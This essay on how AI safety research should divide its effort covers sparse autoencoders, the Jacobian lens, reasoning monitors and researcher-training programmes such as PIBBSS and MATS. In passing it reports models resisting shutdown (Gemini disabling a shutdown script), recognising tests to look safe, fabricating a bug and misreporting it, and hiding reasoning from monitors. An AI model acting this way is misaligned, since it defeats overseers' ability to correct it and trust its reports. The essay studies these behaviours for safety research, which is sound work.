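AI safety may have a deadline, which is easy to add to Kitcher's model. If researchers make discoveries at a steady rate, r is proportional to the time they have. If r is 0.05 for one year of work, all ten of our researchers should work on A when they have only one year. With two years, someone should work on B, though the gain is less than one percentage point. With ten years, they should split 6–4. This supports the defenders of concentration if dangerous AI is very close.

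But ten times as many equally useful workers would make up for having a tenth of the time. AI agents could provide some of that extra labour, and they are currently best at problems with clear tests. If they took over most of the work on A, another person working on it would contribute very little, even with a short deadline. Human researchers would then have a stronger reason to move to B.

A bigger difficulty is that rival approaches in AI safety may fail together. The 6–4 split did so well in the first example because B could be right only when A was wrong. Suppose instead that B can be right only when A is right too, because both depend on the same assumption about future models. A is still right 60% of the time and B 30%. With r at 0.5, the split succeeds 58.3% of the time, slightly less than the 59.6% from putting everyone on A. So moving people between two agendas that share a framing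 may achieve nothing. A less promising agenda could be well worth having if it could still work when the main one failed.

The models of doctors and drugs also assume that the evidence is noisy but unbiased. One batch of patients may mislead, but more batches will eventually reveal the better drug. AI safety resembles these models in that some of its research groups are small and its results are often hard to interpret. But an AI system that recognises a safety test and behaves well during it will pass however many times researchers repeat the test. If all researchers used that test, neither slower communication nor greater stubbornness among them would correct the error.

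The astronomers who made the first picture of a black hole split into four teams, which used different methods to turn the same telescope data into an image. The teams worked separately and compared their pictures only at the end. Because they hadn't influenced one another, the similarity of their results was stronger evidence that the image was real. Teams of AI safety researchers could likewise examine a new model separately and with different methods before seeing one another's conclusions. This would delay communication by weeks at most, and it would be useful even if all the teams studied language models.

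The assumption that fits worst is the one Kitcher states most plainly, that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. AI safety researchers have no agreed test for whether a method will keep a much more capable system safe. To see how this matters, suppose a team working on a wrong approach has a 20% chance of producing a false answer that looks just as good as a true one. Keep r at 0.5, and let A and B again be rivals that can't both be right. If the two teams offer different answers, the field can either pick one at random or refuse to accept both:

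| Policy | Accepts a true answer | Accepts a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on A | 59.6% | 8.0% |
| 6–4 split, picks at random if the teams disagree | 74.7% | 13.3% |
| 6–4 split, accepts neither if they disagree | 66.4% | 4.6% |

If the field picks at random, splitting makes it more likely to accept a true answer but also more likely to accept a false one. Splitting would then be worse than concentrating if the harm from a false answer were more than about three times the benefit of a true one, which is plausible if developers would rely on the false answer to release a dangerous system. If the field instead waits whenever the teams disagree, splitting does better than concentrating on both counts. The second team is then useful partly because it can reveal that the first may be wrong.

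This advantage would shrink if the teams tended to make the same mistakes, and it would disappear if nobody acted on their disagreement. AI safety researchers already disagree about whether current methods will work on more capable systems, and AI companies have mostly continued to build those systems.

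## Whether safety methods still work when AI systems change

Researchers can already study whether safety methods carry over to different AI systems, because language models have changed a lot. A few years ago they mostly answered questions in one go. By 2026 they worked as agents, wrote out long chains of reasoning and often detected when they were being tested. Concentrating on one family of systems looks fairly safe if safety methods kept working through these changes, but risky if small changes broke them. The risk would remain even if the first really dangerous AI turned out to be a language model too.

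### How sparse autoencoders work

When a language model processes a word, each layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers want to know what these numbers mean, but a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network handles far more concepts than the list has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers. The patterns overlap, which works because only a few concepts matter at any moment.

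A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts the original numbers x into strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on for a much longer list of features, with most strengths at zero. It then uses those features to rebuild the original numbers as x̂. In a basic version, researchers train it to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the numbers. The rest is a penalty, scaled by λ, for using many features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at which texts activate it.

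Suppose a tiny network's activity is two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the SAE has three features: "dogs" at (1, 0), "French" at (0, 1) and "contracts" at (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activity perfectly from 1.2 of "dogs" and 1.6 of "French", or from 2 of "contracts". The penalty is 2.8λ for the first answer and 2λ for the second, so training favours "contracts", which is a mistake if the text is a French article about dogs. In real networks, researchers don't know the correct features in advance, so they can't easily tell when this has happened.

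SAEs were attractive because researchers didn't have to decide in advance what to look for, so an SAE might turn up a feature for a dangerous behaviour nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped SAEs would give a readable account of any activity in a network, and the company at one point listed scaling them up and studying their basic science as the team's two main goals. The field was growing quickly, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with the team's Neel Nanda. SAEs also gave these researchers an easy way to show progress, since anyone could try to rebuild a network's activity more accurately with the same number of features.

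### What DeepMind's tests found

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each of the network's numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental cues.

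They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, and trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on about 3,900 from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and innocent requests that looked harmful. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. A classifier with one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about twenty features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between them and the linear probe.

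Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. It did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost information needed for the task.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which may have made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe might otherwise have relied on them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such problems about as well. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing when they found a stronger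 simple method to compare SAEs with.

Smith and colleagues' results came from one task on one model, which is weak evidence, and they said the results were not enough to justify a change of direction. But other groups had been disappointed when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious behaviour.

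These tests used a model that already existed, so they don't show that SAEs stopped working when AI changed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) provides better evidence about change. It reports that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and write long chains of reasoning. A method that explains how a network picks its next word is less helpful when the model's behaviour depends on thousands of words it has already written, each chosen partly at random.

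### What interpretability researchers did next

DeepMind's team admitted to "significant tactical errors". The team had judged SAEs by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt a network's activity, without knowing how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. They now recommend choosing a practical task that stands in for the real goal and trying the simplest methods first. They usually aim to find out within two weeks whether an open-ended idea is promising.

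The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the network's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represents "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the network's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method. The subtracted direction might also have contained something else that affected the model's behaviour, although DeepMind's team doubts this.

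In 2026 Anthropic's researchers also published something more ambitious. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a tiny change in one layer's activity would change the final layer, now or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. They can then turn a layer's activity h into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary:

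scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The model uses the table W to turn activity into words, and norm and softmax rescale the results. The highest scores go to words that this activity generally makes the model more likely to output.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional". In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

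The most useful experiment tested honesty. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles if someone interrupted it, then tested it without interruptions. The test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The model had to write a progress report, which a grader scored from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the ethics-related directions from the network's activity, the score rose back to 0.22. This suggests that the concepts identified with the lens affected what the model did, which is much closer to the evidence DeepMind's team had wanted from SAEs.

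Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. It mostly finds concepts with a one-word name, and it might entirely miss bad behavior that has become automatic. They studied mainly large commercial models and don't know how well their findings apply to smaller ones, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### Herding, correction or both

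SAE research involved some herding, with many researchers adopting the same method and the same measure of progress before anyone had shown that the method beat simple alternatives. DeepMind's team says that in the six months after the early Anthropic paper that popularized SAEs, it learned little about whether its main hope was realistic. One long-standing critic of interpretability thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable.

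But the correction was fairly quick, and it came from people with strong reasons to defend SAEs, including DeepMind's team, which had spent much of 2024 on them. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had once hoped for was probably dead. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the other negative study, also co-wrote the Jacobian lens paper. Anthropic's researchers still used SAEs in some of that paper's experiments, so the field hadn't simply abandoned them for a newer method. It may even risk overcorrecting, as the ulcer researchers did after Palmer's study. Smith and colleagues warned that it is very hard to tell which of the SAEs' flaws are permanent.

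The correction worked because researchers could compare two methods on a model they already had. It changed how people studied language models, but it could not have shown whether language models were the right systems to study.

### The reliance on written reasoning

Written reasoning is a better test of whether safety methods still work when AI systems change. In a standard language model, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. To reason for longer than those layers allow, the model has to write something down and read it back. Developers encouraged this because it led to better answers, and it also gave safety researchers a record of how the model had reached them.

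That record soon proved useful when DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. They read its reasoning, without needing elaborate interpretability tools, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied.

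By 2026 companies relied on written reasoning for much more serious problems. In August, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that such records had been one of the only ways for investigators to work out what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*

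In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that written reasoning was a less reliable guide to GPT-6 Astra than to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier found that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote while reasoning, and had taken this as a good sign for monitoring, but Astra had more control. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers pushed the model to avoid detection, so it shows what could happen more than what usually happens. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on its written reasoning.

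Part of Astra's design also makes some of its reasoning impossible to read. Kahn says OpenAI used a "looped" network, which passes information through the same block of layers several times without producing any text in between. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design. If he is right, companies that avoid looped networks may also find their models harder to monitor later.

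Astra may still be safer overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if some flags were based on what the model wrote while reasoning rather than what it did, part of the improvement might reflect the weaker monitoring.

Some researchers had anticipated the problem. In mid-2025, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Arb Research had been similarly cautious in its list of the assumptions behind mainstream alignment, which ends with "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent."

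In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team called it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words. But they were so unsure what such models would look like that they found the problem hard to study productively, and in such cases they usually preferred to wait for better examples. OpenAI released a partly looped model nine months later. Waiting was reasonable for one team that could probably do more good on other problems, but it is much less reasonable for a whole field, because researchers then start work on the problem only when companies are already selling such models.

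When DeepMind's team gave up on SAEs as a general solution, one of the simple methods it recommended instead was reading a model's reasoning. A researcher who followed this advice still depended on a feature of one generation of models.

### What counts in favour of concentration

Language models have kept improving through 2026, and research on them has remained useful. Probes can monitor a model with little compute, and removing a single direction made Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 usable again. A researcher who had spent those years studying a design that nobody built would have been much less useful to the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

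This success was hard to predict. In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, Leo Gao recalled that when GPT-2 came out, it was unclear whether a program that could write a news story about unicorns was a first step towards AGI or just an amusement. He thought interpretability was in a similar position and could prove essential or a dead end. Defenders can use the example to argue that work on crude systems sometimes leads to important results. Pluralists can also use it, because language models were unfashionable at the time, and a field that had backed only the most respected approaches would have missed them.

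Theoretical research fared worse in these years. MIRI had been the main institution working on agent foundations, but by 2024 Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues no longer thought they could plausibly reach the fundamental understanding of intelligence they had wanted. MIRI stopped its technical research that year and turned to advocacy. In the discussion of DeepMind's change of direction, a researcher who disagreed with Yudkowsky about this worried that the next generation would give up on such understanding before they knew what it was.

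MIRI's decision is evidence that experienced theorists found the problem too hard to solve in time. It isn't evidence that research on language models would solve it, and MIRI's leaders didn't think it would. The decision also shows that an alternative is fragile when it depends mainly on one organisation, whose leaders may change their minds.

Agent foundations and research on current models have nearly opposite weaknesses. A theorem about idealised agents remains true when OpenAI changes its network design, but no such theorem has yet given anyone a way to check Astra. Monitoring written reasoning helped people understand a real attack, then became less reliable with the next model. But concepts can last longer than methods. DeepMind's team notes that people had predicted for years that models would recognise tests, although nobody clearly observed this before 2025. Researchers who took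 the prediction seriously had a reason to distrust a score of 0%.

### The dispute over whether current methods will last

DeepMind's safety researchers plan on the assumption that the current paradigm will last, and many people at the leading companies expect it to produce much more progress. In Arb Research's 2025 comparison of five companies, leaders at three had given dates for fully automated AI research, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035, and those at a fourth expected superintelligence by 2030. These leaders were also raising money based on such forecasts. In 2026, Paul Christiano similarly warned of a possible AI takeover attempt as early as 2027.

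Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI needs to learn how the physical world works and plan by predicting the results of its actions, and that a system can't learn to do either well enough from text. If he is right, safety researchers may be studying systems that companies will eventually replace. Language models have done many things that people claimed they never could, but this progress can't show that the same approach will master everything that remains.

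For safety researchers, it may be more useful to ask which features of current models their methods need:

| Feature of the model | Methods that rely on it | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its activity contains directions that people can interpret | Probes, steering, the Jacobian lens | These worked on Gemma and Claude models in 2025 and 2026 |
| It writes its reasoning in words | Monitoring of written reasoning | A less reliable guide to Astra than to GPT-5.6 Sol |
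| It doesn't recognise tests | Tests of behaviour | Already untrue of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Two of these features have weakened without the paradigm shift that LeCun expects. So the defenders may be right about where AI is going and still overestimate how long their methods will last. The interpretable directions look more durable, and the Jacobian lens can reveal some concepts that a model never writes down. But Gurnee and colleagues studied models in which information passes through the network only once for each word, and the lens may not work as well on looped models. Testing this would be a good use of the field's existing experimental skills.

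### What AI-designed successors could change

AI agents already do a good deal of the research at some AI companies. If they also start to design new models, designs could change more often. Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 10% chance of breaking a safety method. The method would have about a 66% chance of surviving four changes, but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty. Using several methods would offer some protection, but much less if they all depended on the same feature of a model's design.

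The changes may also tend to make models' reasoning harder to read. Kahn reports studies in which looped networks matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. If a company told an agent to make models cheaper, without telling it to keep their reasoning readable, the agent would have good reason to choose such a design, even with no hostile intent.

Agents could also repair safety methods faster. Using the Jacobian lens on a new model requires recalculating one matrix per layer from about a thousand prompts, which is easy to automate. Finding out that a method no longer works is harder. DeepMind's researchers worked on SAEs for much of a year before they had convincing evidence against the method, although they could test it whenever they liked. If new designs arrived every few weeks, a company might rely on a broken method through several generations of models.

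Companies could instead agree to preserve the features that safety methods need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, with "thoughtful technical specifications". Human and AI designers could both follow it. But a company that kept to the standard might have to give up large savings in computing costs that were still open to its competitors. Kokotajlo himself worried that even if OpenAI went no further with such designs, others might.

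## Programmes that train researchers to bring new approaches

If developers keep changing AI systems in ways that break safety methods, the field will need people who have been working on other approaches. Most of these approaches are so small that even a modest training programme could make a difference to one. But training tends to make newcomers more like their teachers. Programmes have tried to avoid this by using mentors who don't push their own agenda, by recruiting people who already belong to another discipline, or by bringing theorists together and letting them decide what the programme covers.

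### Refine

Refine ran at Conjecture for three months in 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi wanted it to produce researchers who each had a radically different agenda, as Wentworth, Christiano and Byrnes do. He paid a stipend, travel and housing for five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in the field, and two more had thought about alignment a lot on their own. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers come to know things, then ten weeks writing up ideas and getting feedback.

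Shimi was a generalist mentor, whose role was to see the strengths and weaknesses of almost any approach rather than steer people towards a problem of his own. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Byrnes, agreed to read some of the work and say whether it excited them.

A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi found that none of the five participants had met its original aim. He had advertised on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and the closely related rationalist community, so his applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for the traits that independent researchers need from the start, since every participant fell short on at least one. The sessions had mostly covered his own theories and feedback on people's ideas. He now thought participants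 should begin with an overview of existing research and practice at finding flaws in models of alignment.

The first and last of these reasons are in tension. Shimi wanted people less like existing researchers, but he also wanted to teach them much more of what existing researchers know before they developed their own ideas. Someone with that grounding will waste less time on irrelevant ideas, but may also give up some relevant ones that the field has wrongly dismissed.

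Shimi was still happy with much of what came out of Refine. All five participants told him they had got a lot out of it, and he thought they had all ended up with a deep understanding of the alignment problem. Alignment researchers gave both positive and negative feedback, which Shimi read generously, giving the positive comments extra weight because the field is so negative in general.

None out of five is weak evidence that the method can't work. If each participant had a 10% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. At that rate, Shimi would have needed 22 participants for a 90% chance of at least one success. He said he didn't know of any comparable figures from other programmes.

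He also made his count within weeks, too early to include what people involved in Refine did later. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, went on to help organise the ILIAD conference. PIBBSS credits him with bringing the academic Dan Murfet into AI safety, which led to the developmental interpretability agenda, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Lucas Teixeira, who helped run Refine, later became research director at PIBBSS. Both men might have done the same things without Refine, so their careers don't prove that it worked.

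Shimi decided not to run a second cohort, mainly because he had come to doubt the aim. Training new people to look for new directions leaves them to work out what solving alignment requires, which is the hardest question. That might be sensible if the field had plenty of time, but Shimi thought it didn't, and he had his own plan for working on the question directly. He also thought he was worse at running programmes than almost every other organiser he knew. These were good reasons for Shimi to stop, but they give little reason to stop to someone who runs programmes well and has no such plan. Shimi also thought other programmes were by then filling most of the gap. He didn't expect MATS to reach people with very different backgrounds, but thought PIBBSS might.

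### PIBBSS

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021. The organisation now calls itself PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence), but its fellowship keeps the old name. The fellowship lasts about three months and pairs researchers from other disciplines, who typically have a doctorate or are close to one, with mentors from AI safety.

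The first cohort, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, and two from economics. In its retrospective, PIBBSS estimated that at least 6–10 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

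Outsiders could not easily check the estimate of progress, because the fellows had published so little. The organisers called this perhaps the main thing to improve. Academics tended to aim for full papers, which are slow to write, when a forum post would have let others criticise the idea sooner. One reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the research it praised, and the organisers said much of it wasn't public yet.

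The retrospective is more informative about which kinds of project struggled. About half the projects dealt with the theory of agents, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Philosophers and physicists already discuss these subjects in similar terms, so fellows from those fields could talk to their mentors fairly easily. Projects that tried to apply another discipline to current machine learning had more trouble, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. A biologist who wants to use evolutionary theory to explain deep learning needs a detailed account of which parts of the two processes correspond, which nobody had. The projects that overcame this mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. There were only about five such projects, but they suggest that a person needs some knowledge of both fields to transfer an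 idea between them.

In 2023 the organisers tried to fix the shortage of written work by asking fellows for three progress reports, and ended the programme with a public symposium. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić's *Retrospective* (2024) lists 18 fellows, 17 of whom submitted written work. On average, they had about three more years of research experience than the previous year's fellows. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, looked for abilities that might emerge in groups of language models but not in single ones. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, designed rules that would make AI companies liable for risks too large to insure. Another fellow learned that some methods from computational neuroscience "might not translate to anything useful in interpretability".

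The 2024 cohort was smaller, with 12 fellows, and more senior again. PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. It also highlighted one mentor's praise for "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is a good result for someone new to the area, but it ranks the paper against other mechanistic interpretability papers, and the programme was meant to find different kinds of work. Judging by the project descriptions, about five of the 18 fellows in 2023 worked directly on language models, compared with six of the 12 in 2024.

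PIBBSS was still growing in 2026. After a summer cohort in London, it planned its first winter fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) reported over 73 past fellows. PrincInt had also advertised two-year research posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto, on the mathematics of interpretability. In early 2025, each additional fellow cost about $30,000 for three months. At that rate, 20 fellows would cost roughly $600,000, plus the organisation's fixed costs. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on its admissions team, wrote that PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding, even though it was betting on long-term research.

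### From neuroscience to transformers

The best-known success at PIBBSS is the work of Adam Shai, who had spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. He joined PIBBSS's longer programme for affiliates and helped bring computational mechanics into AI safety. Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about what an observer has to remember about the past to predict what comes next.

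Suppose a machine contains one of two coins and keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 50%, and at first you think each is equally likely. After one head, the chance that the machine contains the biased coin is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After a second head it is 76%. If the first toss had been tails, the chance would have fallen to 17%. To predict the next toss, you only need to remember this one number, your current belief. You can draw it as a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three possible coins you would need a point in a triangle, and each toss would move the point.

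A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also has to predict what comes next. Shai and his colleagues reported in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) that transformers contain a map of this kind in the numbers that one layer passes to the next. PIBBSS describes the results as initial evidence that computational mechanics is useful for interpretability. The approach is attractive because a theorist can in principle work out how the points should be arranged and then look for that arrangement in a network.

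PIBBSS introduced Shai to the field, and an experienced machine-learning engineer on its staff improved the quality and speed of his experiments. Shai then founded an organisation, Simplex, and was due to mentor people at MATS. If a newcomer becomes a mentor, more people can learn an approach that nobody taught before.

But Ammann pointed out that the ideas behind Shai's agenda were already fairly mature when PIBBSS began to support them, so this case doesn't show that three months is enough to develop an approach from nothing. Shai also used his new tools to study current models, so he brought a new agenda to the prosaic framing.

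It is also hard to say which programme deserves credit for a success. PIBBSS and MATS both name Simplex among the organisations their alumni have started. Both claims can be true, since an organisation can have several founders and one founder can attend several programmes. But adding up the programmes' reported successes would count Simplex twice.

### Whether PIBBSS should stay "weird"

When Ryan Kidd, who then co-led MATS, made a grant to PIBBSS in 2024, his main reservation was that the organisation seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He understood that funders might prefer this, but thought it would be a mistake. He believed the field needed a home for "weird ideas", and considered PIBBSS the most reputable and competent one available.

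Kidd argues for such a home partly because of the kind of researcher it might produce. MATS had sorted safety researchers into types, including "Iterators", who improve an existing line of work through experiments, and "Connectors", who join theory to experiment and sometimes start a new line. Employers rarely advertise for Connectors, but the few Connectors who succeed tend to build organisations that employ others. Kidd thought Connectors needed 12–24 months to develop. At the time, MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and most of its fellows were Iterators.

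The colleague who answered for PIBBSS denied that it was abandoning its purpose of developing new conceptual frames without pressure to find an immediate use for them. He preferred such research to involve experiments on current models, but he didn't think his preference should determine who got a fellowship. He also saw a stronger case for hosting purely theoretical work now that MIRI had stopped doing it.

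To describe the gap she wanted PIBBSS to fill, Ammann adapted the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to rate how close an invention is to working. At levels 1–3, an idea is too vague for most funders or researchers to judge. By levels 5–7, it has some evidence behind it and other people can take it up. She thought almost nobody was helping ideas move quickly through the early stages. On this view, running experiments doesn't make PIBBSS less weird, because experiments turn weird ideas into ones that other people can use.

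An interpretability researcher who had mentored at PIBBSS defended having some ordinary interpretability work there. He wanted 10–20% of fellows to do experiments, about half of them in interpretability. He argued that PIBBSS would admit people whom MATS would turn down, and that very selective programmes lose variety. If unusual backgrounds are unrelated to measured ability, only one in ten of the people in the top tenth for ability will also be in the tenth with the most unusual backgrounds. He also thought that theorists and experimenters learned from sharing a building.

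The two sides were closer than the word "weird" suggests, since everyone who gave a figure wanted at least four-fifths of the fellows to do something other than machine-learning experiments. About half of the 2024 cohort's projects were on language models, which looks like a bigger shift than the organisers had said they wanted, although some of those projects were theoretical. PIBBSS seems to have noticed, because in its 2024 retrospective it promised a better balance of research directions in future.

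Kidd also had a reservation about how PIBBSS chose its applicants and projects, and urged it to publish its methods so that others could criticise them. The leader of the 2024 fellowship agreed that PIBBSS wasn't doing this very well, but wanted critics from outside AI safety too, because people who do basic research often have quite different motives. Kidd admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate the speculative research he was funding and had to defer to experts, including the organisation asking for the money.

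### MATS and the preferences of mentors

MATS is far bigger and uses an apprenticeship model. It chooses mentors first, then admits fellows who suit them, and each fellow usually works out a project with a mentor in the early weeks. The summer 2026 cohort was to be the largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). A participant in the 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than the later apprenticeships.

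An unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data, apparently made for its own staff, shows how the matching can work against people from distant fields. Part of it, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), records 2,203 applications for that summer and 126 offers. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) gives the formula for people who applied to do experimental research, the largest group:

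score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplies an applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it is close, and by 0.60 if it is distant, then adds up the total. If a machine-learning researcher and a marine biologist would both get 8 out of 10 for everything before this adjustment, the machine-learning researcher's total would be 8 and the biologist's 6.4. Even with a perfect 10 for research skills, the biologist's total would reach only 7.

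The analysis calls these multipliers "essentially optimal", but it tested how well they predicted which applicants the mentors would rank. They may therefore accurately describe what mentors like. They don't show whether the marine biologist would have done worse research, and the 2026 fellows had only just started at the time of the analysis.

Earlier cohorts give some reason for doubt. MATS (2026) reports that in three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Few people with low scores were admitted, so the test might still help rule out people who can't program. But in the three cohorts for which the analysis gives figures, everything known from the applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Because selection is this uncertain, MATS could probably admit a few more people from distant fields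 without lowering its standards by much.

MATS has good reasons for its apprenticeship model, since a mentor who knows a subject can spot a bad experiment in its first week, while a generalist may not notice until the end. Apprenticeship can also spread an unusual approach once it has a mentor. The organisations due to take fellows in summer 2026 included the Alignment Research Center and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. MATS consults experts with a range of views before it picks mentors, and it has many to choose from. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors wanted 223 fellows between them, but MATS expected to accept only 80. Taking on one unusual mentor could therefore increase variety more than changing the formula for applicants.

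The programme has also become longer since Kidd compared it with PIBBSS. MATS (2026) says about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of 6–12 months, which gives some of them the time he thought a Connector needed. To continue, they need their mentor's endorsement and a good result from reviewers who don't know whose work it is. A fellow whose work has moved away from the mentor's interests may find the endorsement harder to get.

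### ILIAD

ILIAD is a conference on the mathematics of alignment, first held in the summer of 2024. The organisers announced the third one, in 2026, as a five-day event for more than 100 people. Anyone who attends can propose and lead a session, and the organisers don't have to match newcomers with mentors. This format suits theorists who already have ideas and need colleagues who can find the mistakes in them, but it does much less for a biologist who doesn't yet know what alignment researchers disagree about.

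Iliad has since begun to train people too. It offered a three-week course right after the 2026 conference and fellowships of about three months, one of them run with PrincInt. Iliad's *Announcing* says it will choose applicants for its later 2026 programmes by their "estimated mathematical strength". That should bring in people who wouldn't score well on MATS's coding tests, though they may be as similar to one another as MATS's participants are. Later in the year, Iliad (2026) added three more fellowship cohorts, saying that time was short, which is also the reason defenders of concentration usually give for having researchers work on current models.

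The support that programmes offer also reflects the kind of work they expect. These terms come from the 2026 announcements by PIBBSS, MATS and Iliad:

| Programme | Length | Money for each fellow | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, winter | about 3 months | $3,000 a month | Accommodation, workday meals and a return flight |
| MATS, autumn | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing | Housing, meals and travel |
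| Iliad, autumn | about 3 months | $6,000 a month for travel and housing | Mentoring and a place at a London research centre |

MATS gives each fellow a computing budget larger than their pay. That makes sense for people who train and test language models, but a computing budget is of little use to a philosopher.

### Why distant disciplines are hard to reach

PIBBSS did best at attracting people from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences. It did worse with biology and computational social science, and worst with the theoretical social sciences, such as political theory, legal theory and institutional economics. In 2023 it again had more success with people who study natural systems than with those who study social ones. Weil, a legal scholar who moved into AI safety, was an exception.

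Critics of the field's assumptions about values and society would most like to hear from these disciplines. Only two of the 20 fellows in 2022 worked on the ethical and social effects of machine learning. A programme could therefore bring many new disciplines into AI safety and still add hardly anyone who would object to how the field describes the problem.

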